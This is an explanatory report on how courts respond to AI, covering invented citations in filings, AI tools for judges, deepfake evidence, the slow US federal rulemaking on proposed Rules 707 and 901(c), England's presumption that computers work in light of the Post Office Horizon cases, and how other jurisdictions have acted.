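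An automatic citation check would exclude almost nobody. When someone uploads a brief, the court's filing system could look up every case and list those it can't find. The person could then correct the brief before the other side spends money on it. Free Law Project already has software that does the lookup, so the main cost would be connecting it to the courts' systems. The check should warn people rather than reject their filings, because a real but obscure decision may be missing from the database and the deadline may be that night. The check would not catch a real case that the brief misdescribes.

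Some courts rely on written warnings instead. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, warns people without lawyers that they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that a judge could dismiss their lawsuit over inaccuracies. A general warning takes even less work than a citation check, but it can't show a plaintiff which of the 25 cases she cited doesn't exist.

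### AI tools for judges

Arbel wants courts to use AI to increase their capacity. He is more interested in programs that help judges find things in long files than in ones that decide cases. A program could label exhibit 182A as the sale agreement for a house, or copy out the clause that sets the delivery date. A judge could ask whether a brief mentions the statute of limitations, then read the passage. He compares such a program to an earnest lawyer of middling ability who is always on call. The judge would have to check any answer that mattered to the decision.

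Few judges seem to rely on AI day to day. Most federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey had tried it at work, but fewer than one in four used it every week. A fifth prohibit it in their chambers and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. LawSites reports that 17% of respondents to the 2025 survey of state and local courts said their court used generative AI.

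Several of the 13 judges researchers interviewed in late 2025 said they treat AI like a judicial intern and ask it only questions to which they already know the general answer, according to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. This caution makes errors easier to spot, but it also limits how much time AI can save.

There is much less evidence about the results of using AI in courts than about its use. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Survey of State Courts Report* (2026) concludes that AI is already making courts more efficient, but it relies on a survey and focus groups, not measurements of how long the work takes. In England, an adviser to law firms told the Law Gazette that Ministry of Justice pilots are speeding up family court lists while people without lawyers are submitting large numbers of AI-written filings.

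Brazil has gone further than most countries, with courts that are developing their own generative AI systems for core judicial work (Ferrari, 2026). But its backlog is still large. According to Chambers and Partners' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, Brazil has 14.7 times as many pending cases relative to population as the EU average. Its judges are more productive than European ones, but each receives 8.4 times as many new cases. Companies there now answer automated claims with automated responses. The backlog might be larger without AI, so these figures can't show whether the courts' own tools work.

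A court could test a summarising tool by giving judges summaries for a random half of motions. It could compare how long rulings took with and without summaries, and ask reviewers who had not seen the summaries to look for arguments the judges had missed. Measuring speed alone would not be enough, because judges can always save time by reading less.

Shah and Levy would also let federal judges draft opinions with AI, which they believe current policy prohibits. The judiciary's July 2025 guidance does not appear to ban this, so the main obstacle is probably the time it takes to verify AI output.

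### Error, bias and the right to a human decision

A judge can catch some AI errors easily. If a summary says that a contract chose Alabama law, she can check the contract. Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the homeowner in the roof case mentions on page 20 of an angry brief that the insurer inspected the roof a month before the storm and found it in good condition. If the summary leaves this out, nothing prompts the judge to look for it. People without lawyers are probably most at risk, because they often don't know which of their facts matters most.

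Arbel responds to concerns about bias by arguing that a program has no stake in the case, that human clerks have biases too, and that a summary has only a remote effect on the decision. This is convincing for a program that labels exhibits, but less so for one that sorts cases by how promising they look. Self-represented plaintiffs almost always lose, so a program trained on past outcomes might rank all their cases last. A clever litigant could also learn to write filings that the program rates highly.

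The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined whether people have a right to a human decision. Experiments suggest that people see human judges as fairer than automated ones. Writing an opinion makes a judge think through the reasons for it, and Richard Re, another legal scholar, fears that judges who let AI draft their opinions will reason less carefully and feel less responsible for the result. Arbel accepts much of this but thinks that courts can meet most of the ethical objections by keeping a human judge in charge. He also argues that critics should compare AI with realistic alternatives such as higher fees, which turn people away without anyone considering their case.

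He is right about the comparison, but a human judge is a safeguard only if she does more than approve what the program gives her. The two federal judges who withdrew AI-tainted rulings in 2025 were formally in charge, but neither caught the errors before the rulings came out. Courts could let AI label, search and check documents freely, but require a judge to read the losing side's main brief before ending a case. With a 25-page limit, that would take about an hour.

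## Are courts adapting fast enough to keep correcting errors?

A judge who wants people to certify their citations can issue an order within days, but changing the Federal Rules of Evidence takes years, even when nobody objects. Whether courts can keep up with AI therefore depends partly on which errors judges can handle without a new rule.

### The stages of a federal rule

The Rules Enabling Act of 1934 authorizes the Supreme Court to make the federal rules of procedure and evidence, which committees of judges and lawyers draft. The table compares the usual calendar with the dates for Rule 707, a proposed rule on machine output offered as evidence without an expert witness. The dates come from National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

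| Stage | Usual timing | Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee drafts a text and votes to publish it | As many meetings as it needs | 2 May 2025 |
| Standing Committee, which oversees the drafters, approves publication | June | 10 June 2025 |
| Public comment | August to February | 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
| Advisory committee reviews the comments | May | 7 May 2026, not advanced |
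| Standing Committee and Judicial Conference approve the rule | June and September | Sent back for study in June 2026 |
| Supreme Court adopts it | By 1 May of the next year | |
| Congress may block it | Until 1 December | |

Most of the time it takes to change a federal evidence rule is spent waiting. The evidence committee normally meets only twice a year, because its members are judges, lawyers and professors with other jobs. Drafts normally go out for comment once a year, in August, and lawyers then get six months to study them. The Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body, considers rules at its September meeting. The Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress by 1 May, and Congress then has seven months to object.

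Before the May vote, Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) pointed out that approval would only send Rule 707 on to these later bodies. On the usual calendar, it could then have taken effect in December 2027. If the committee instead publishes a revised text in August 2027, the earliest date becomes December 2029. This fits the May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version of the rule was more than three years away.

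Proposed rules have only one publication date a year, so a small delay can postpone publication by twelve months. In autumn 2025 a government shutdown put court employees on unpaid leave and slowed the committee's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. Before proposing a rule, several judges also wanted to know how often deepfakes came up. The Federal Judicial Center's survey provided that information in time for the May meeting. If the results had arrived in June, a committee eager to publish would probably have missed that year's date.

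Congress can skip the rulemaking process by writing a rule itself, as it did in 1994 for evidence of a defendant's earlier sexual assaults, but it seldom does.

### What judges can change in weeks

Judges already have most of the authority they need to deal with invented citations. Judge Schwall in Atlanta adopted his standing order on AI eleven days after the appeals court ruled in *Shahid*. The English High Court decided *Ayinde* more than a year before the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, finished its study of AI in court documents.

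Deepfakes are harder for courts to adapt to, because a trial judge can't raise the standard for authentication. A judge who required proof that a recording was more likely than not genuine would repeat the error the appeals court corrected in *Evans*, the Idaho birth certificate case. Only a new rule, a statute or a higher court's new reading of the current rule can change that standard.

A judge can still control the timetable. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* advises lawyers in eastern Virginia to raise doubts about authenticity at the first planning conferences. There, the judge could order both sides to preserve their phones, exchange original files and disclose by a set date any claim that evidence is fake. These orders would achieve much of what the notice clause in draft Rule 901(c) is meant to do, without waiting until 2029. But they would protect only the people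 in that judge's courtroom, and a hearing on a protective order may come too soon for any of these steps.

Appeal decisions reach more people than one judge's order, but they require a losing party with the means to appeal, and cases that settle produce no precedent.

### The case for waiting

If a rule is written too early and defines AI by the products of 2026, it may not fit the ones people use in 2029, and correcting it would mean going through the same stages again. LCJ asked the evidence committee how its drafts could stay workable as technology changes. The committee has already had this problem with Rule 707, whose revised definition of AI may leave out the AirTag in *Gafford*.

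Waiting can also produce better information. A witness at the January 2026 hearing told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the extra time needed to get Rule 707 right was "well worth it", partly because judges' experience would improve the text. Bloomberg Law adds that the delay may reveal whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

But unless the Federal Judicial Center repeats its survey and someone asks state judges the same questions, the committee could know little more in 2028 than it does now.

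The committee also has less time to spare than it may appear. Keeping the text of Rule 901(c) ready saves only the drafting stage, and the remaining stages take about 31 months from a May vote to publish. If the number of fakes in court doubled every year, it would be six times as high by the time the rule took effect. To have the rule in force before the problem became intolerable, the committee would have to act when it was a sixth of that size. Rebecca Delfino, whose rival proposal the committee rejected, warned in 2024 that judges would wait at least three to five years for help with deepfakes, according to Law360. On the present calendar, five years looks like the minimum.

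The committee could shorten the wait by publishing Rule 901(c) for comment without committing to adopt it. It effectively did this with Rule 707, which it published and then held back. If deepfakes later became common, the committee could approve the published text in May and have it in force 19 months later, a year sooner than if it started from a private draft. A major rewrite would cancel the time saved, because the new text would need its own round of comments.

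### England's presumption that computers work

English law has tried both a strict rule about machine evidence and a lenient one, and had trouble with each. Under section 69 of a 1984 statute, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. As computers spread, this became a nuisance in cases that relied on something as ordinary as a shop till, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, suggests that people had come to trust computers as they grew familiar with them. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence otherwise.

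Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Because courts presumed that computers worked correctly, defendants had to prove that Horizon was faulty, even though the Post Office controlled the system.

On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for views on changing the presumption. More than a year later, a member of the House of Lords asked about the outcome and said the process had taken too long. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a bill amendment to abolish the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged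 it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

She withdrew the amendment the same day. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said a meeting had given him the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. That route may be quicker than a statute, but he complained that it left the presumption in place. Lord Beamish thought the government had put reform in the "too hard to deal with" category.

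Lord Arbuthnot also described a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He remarked that their criminal courts had not stopped functioning. This second-hand summary doesn't show how much faulty evidence the stricter rules keep out, but it weakens the claim that a court can't function without the presumption.

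Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how somebody harmed by a computer error could make a case without access to the system behind it. Her question also applies to the first step of draft Rule 901(c) and to Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment, since both leave it to the opponent to raise a challenge. Such a rule protects people who can find evidence of a fault, which the subpostmasters mostly could not do.

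### How other courts have responded

Courts that acted alone moved fastest. Singapore's courts issued a guide that took effect in October 2024. It allows people to use generative AI, makes them responsible for the result and requires them to disclose its use only if the court asks. The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued a stricter practice note, a set of instructions for conducting cases, which took effect on 3 February 2025. It bars people from using generative AI to write the content of affidavits and witness statements, and requires experts to get the court's permission to use it in their reports. Anyone who uses it for written submissions must verify that the cited authorities exist.

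In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, just before the Australian note took effect (*Use of AI in preparing court documents*). The group consulted the public from February 2026 and published 15 recommendations on 29 October (Gowling WLG, *AI In Court*, 2026). That took 21 months, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee still has to write the practice direction that would implement them.

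The council did not go as far as New South Wales. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* reports that it rejected both a general duty to declare the use of AI and a requirement to get permission. But under its proposal, witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. If an employee asked an AI assistant to turn her notes on a failed software project into a polished account, proofreading the result would not satisfy this rule. Even if every fact were hers, the assistant might have chosen which events to stress or made one seem to cause another. Experts could use AI in this way if they gave enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

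The English study's main weakness is that its terms of reference left out people without lawyers, who account for most of the incidents on Matthew Lee's British list. The council spent 21 months mostly on people who already had professional regulators. So many people raised the problem anyway that the working group asked the council to consider guidance for people without lawyers "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

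Canada has the clearest before-and-after figures, and they are discouraging. Its Federal Court requires people to disclose generative AI in their filings, and Ontario requires a certificate that every cited case is authentic. Yet the number of Canadian decisions that flag invented cases has kept growing, from 80 in 2025 to a yearly rate of about 125 in early 2026. The rise could partly reflect growing use of AI. Macintosh Zheng suggests that certificates fail because people who don't know chatbots invent cases will sign in good faith.

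Ontario may soon give American rule-makers a more useful example. A committee there consulted lawyers in 2025 on rules for AI evidence and has since sent a proposal to the province's Attorney General. In November 2026 a member of the drafting subcommittee expected the final text imminently (Legal 500, *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon*, 2026). Under the consultation draft, a party could challenge an item as AI-made or AI-altered. The judge would then exclude it unless the party offering it showed that its value as evidence exceeded its prejudicial effect. Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman proposed a very similar test for the American federal courts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association responded to the consultation much as the US Justice Department had responded to Rule 707, saying that existing law could handle such cases.

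If Ontario adopts the test, the American committee could study how judges there apply it instead of waiting for enough deepfake cases in American courts. Ontario's courts could help by recording how often parties make these challenges, what proof they offer, and how judges rule.

The European Union has focused on the tools that courts use. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as human oversight on systems that help judges research facts and law, which it classes as high-risk. These duties apply only some years after the Act's adoption. National law still governs how courts handle forged recordings and invented citations.

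| System | Main step | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Guide that allows AI and holds the user responsible | Took effect October 2024 |
| New South Wales | Practice note that bars AI-written testimony | Took effect February 2025 |
| Ontario | Rules for AI evidence | With the Attorney General |
| England and Wales | Declarations by witnesses and experts | Recommended October 2026 |
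| US federal courts | Rules 707 and 901(c) | December 2029 at the earliest |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Americans, because a practice note about preparing documents is easier to write than a rule about what a jury may hear. There is also little evidence so far of what the faster courts gained.

### Does AI wear institutions down?

Some critics think AI threatens courts in a way that better rules can't repair. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make this argument about the rule of law, universities and the press.

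1. Institutions last because they can adapt while people continue to accept their knowledge and decisions as legitimate.
2. They adapt through people who have expertise, work together and feel able to challenge the usual way of doing things. Transparency and accountability make this possible.
3. AI systems weaken these habits. People who depend on them lose expertise, reach decisions without the argument that should come first, and have less to do with each other.
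4. Institutions cannot repair this damage as fast as it occurs.

The fourth step is implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that the two authors blame the design of AI systems more than their misuse. Banning a few bad uses would therefore not address their criticism.

The first two steps describe courts fairly well. Judge Neals withdrew his CorMedix opinion because a lawyer knew the cases well enough to spot its errors and was willing to tell a federal judge about them. A written rule would have done little to correct the opinion if no lawyer had done this.

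The third step holds for some uses of AI but not others. The intern who gave ChatGPT his research, and the people who let the result through, skipped the thinking that the court relied on. But a lawyer who uses software to find false citations in an opponent's brief makes the adversarial system work better. Judge Braswell in Colorado can follow the arguments of people without lawyers more easily when they draft with AI. Because the effect depends so much on the use, courts can influence it, a point the argument from design tends to leave out.

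The fourth step is a claim about how fast institutions adapt, and the first three steps give no reason to believe it. Only some institutions change faster than the technology harms them. The timetable for making court rules is better evidence of whether courts can do so than anything about how AI works in general.

### Photocopiers, digital photographs and electronic filing

One reason for optimism is that courts have absorbed new technology before. Photocopiers made duplicates cheap, and since 1975 the federal evidence rules have generally admitted a duplicate as readily as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Digital photographs are much easier to alter than film, but judges still admitted them on the testimony of witnesses who had seen the scene. Courts also moved their paper files online, and Purdue Global Law School describes a gradual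 20-year shift in the rules from paper towards electronic records.

Courts relied on witnesses, originals and the risk of punishment, so they didn't have to learn to recognise every altered copy. All three still work against many AI fakes. Draft Rule 901(c) also resembles the 1975 rule on duplicates, since both let courts trust an item until the opponent gives a reason to doubt it.

The comparison is weaker on realism, because a photocopier reproduced something that existed and a good photographic forgery took skill. *The Authentication Illusion*, as summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), argues that the evidence rules assume, without saying so, that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least notice when their judgement is failing. The video tests by Shykula and colleagues cast doubt on the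 first ability, and the finding that people are just as confident when judging fakes casts doubt on the second.

AI also differs from earlier technologies in how many filings it makes possible and how little effort each one takes. Photocopiers and electronic filing made documents easier to copy and deliver, but someone still had to spend time writing them, whereas a chatbot can write new ones. Self-represented federal cases already generate far more docket entries than they did before AI.

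The justice system has also adapted to digital evidence less well than optimists suggest. It kept running for thirty years, but the work piled up. In July 2026, police in England and Wales were still managing evidence under guidance from 1996, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Officers had to write a summary of every file that might be relevant, although an average fraud case now contains more than four million documents. The government's solution is to let AI do much of the sorting.

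### Do early failures prompt repair?

An embarrassing mistake can show a court what to fix before many people are harmed, but it can also use up the time and goodwill the court needs to fix it.

| What to watch | If failures prompt repair | If failures wear courts down |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | A falling share of briefs contain one | The share stays high despite new rules |
| Judges' time | Checking tools free some of it | Each case gets less, and delays follow |
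| Openness and access | Temporary limits end | Courts narrow rights and publish less |
| Public trust | Recovers after a correction | Keeps falling even after corrections |

The existing counts can't settle the first row because nobody has a random sample of briefs. Elsewhere, there are signs of improvement. Westlaw and Lexis now label opinions that discuss suspected hallucinations, and Judge Wingate has a second clerk review every draft. There are also signs of strain. When two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress, the judiciary's policymaking body cited deepfakes among its objections, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

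The judiciary opposed cameras in court before deepfakes became a concern. Footage of hearings would give forgers material, but official recordings would also help expose forgeries. Law360 reports that the fake video of Judge Furman on social media claims he sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican". A recording of the real sentencing would be the easiest rebuttal. In *Mendones*, a genuine video of the witness exposed the fakes.

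The Post Office Horizon cases are the best-documented example of courts missing a warning. Subpostmasters had complained about the Horizon software for years before 555 of them sued the Post Office together. In 2019, twenty years after the convictions began, a High Court judge eventually found that the earlier versions of the software had not been reliable. Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. According to Lord Beamish in Parallel Parliament, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position.

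The warning has still not been fully acted on. A few subpostmasters say they were wrongly convicted because of Capture, an earlier program that ran from floppy disks. In March 2026, the first of those cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband faced a longer wait.

Errors prompt repair when the people they harm can prove them to someone with power to act. A lawyer who finds an invented case can prove it in minutes, so courts will probably get better at dealing with those. A tenant who loses to a forged text message may have no way to prove the forgery, and the judge who believed it gets no sign that anything went wrong. Her case is closer to that of the subpostmasters, and for cases like these the pessimists have the better argument.

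### Trust in courts, and cases about AI harm

Trust in American courts fell sharply before AI could have had much effect on it. In Gallup polls, 35% of Americans had confidence in their judicial system and courts in 2024, down from 59% in 2020. Courts had flagged few invented citations by then, and political disputes about the Supreme Court and the prosecutions of Donald Trump are more likely causes. According to a Jotwell review of Hartzog and Silbey's paper, trust in institutions of every kind has dropped year after year.

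AI could still make things worse, since courts that fewer people trust can less easily withstand losing more trust. Parallel Parliament quotes Baroness Kidron's warning that presuming computers reliable in an age of deepfakes "creates distrust in the law". National polls will not test this well, because they mostly reflect opinions about famous cases. A court could learn more from a yearly survey asking people whose cases had just ended whether they thought the judge had seen genuine evidence.

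Anyone harmed by an AI system needs a court with time to hear the case, and British fraud cases give some idea of how long a case can take. Mondaq's *Fraud In The Digital Age*, which summarises an official review, reports that criminals now use AI to imitate company executives and write convincing scam messages. Fraud victims wait more than 18 months on average for a decision on whether to charge anyone. Serious cases then take another 442 days in the Crown Court, twice as long as ordinary ones. Only about 1% of reported frauds lead to any outcome in the criminal justice system.

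The review attributes the delays to causes including the huge volume of digital material, a lack of specialists and fragmented enforcement. It does not list AI-written filings as a cause, so these delays can't be used to show that AI in the courts is slowing down cases about AI harm. Self-represented cases in the American federal courts have not slowed in their first six months. Neither set of figures covers lawsuits over something an AI system did separately from other cases.

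A researcher could look for such delays by starting with the federal opinions involving AI that *Visible to the Court* examined. She would match each claim that an AI system had harmed someone to a similar claim without AI in the same court. If the AI cases waited longer for a first ruling, she would still need to read the files to learn why. A judge may need more time to understand a new kind of product, or the company may be fighting to keep its system secret, as the Post Office did.
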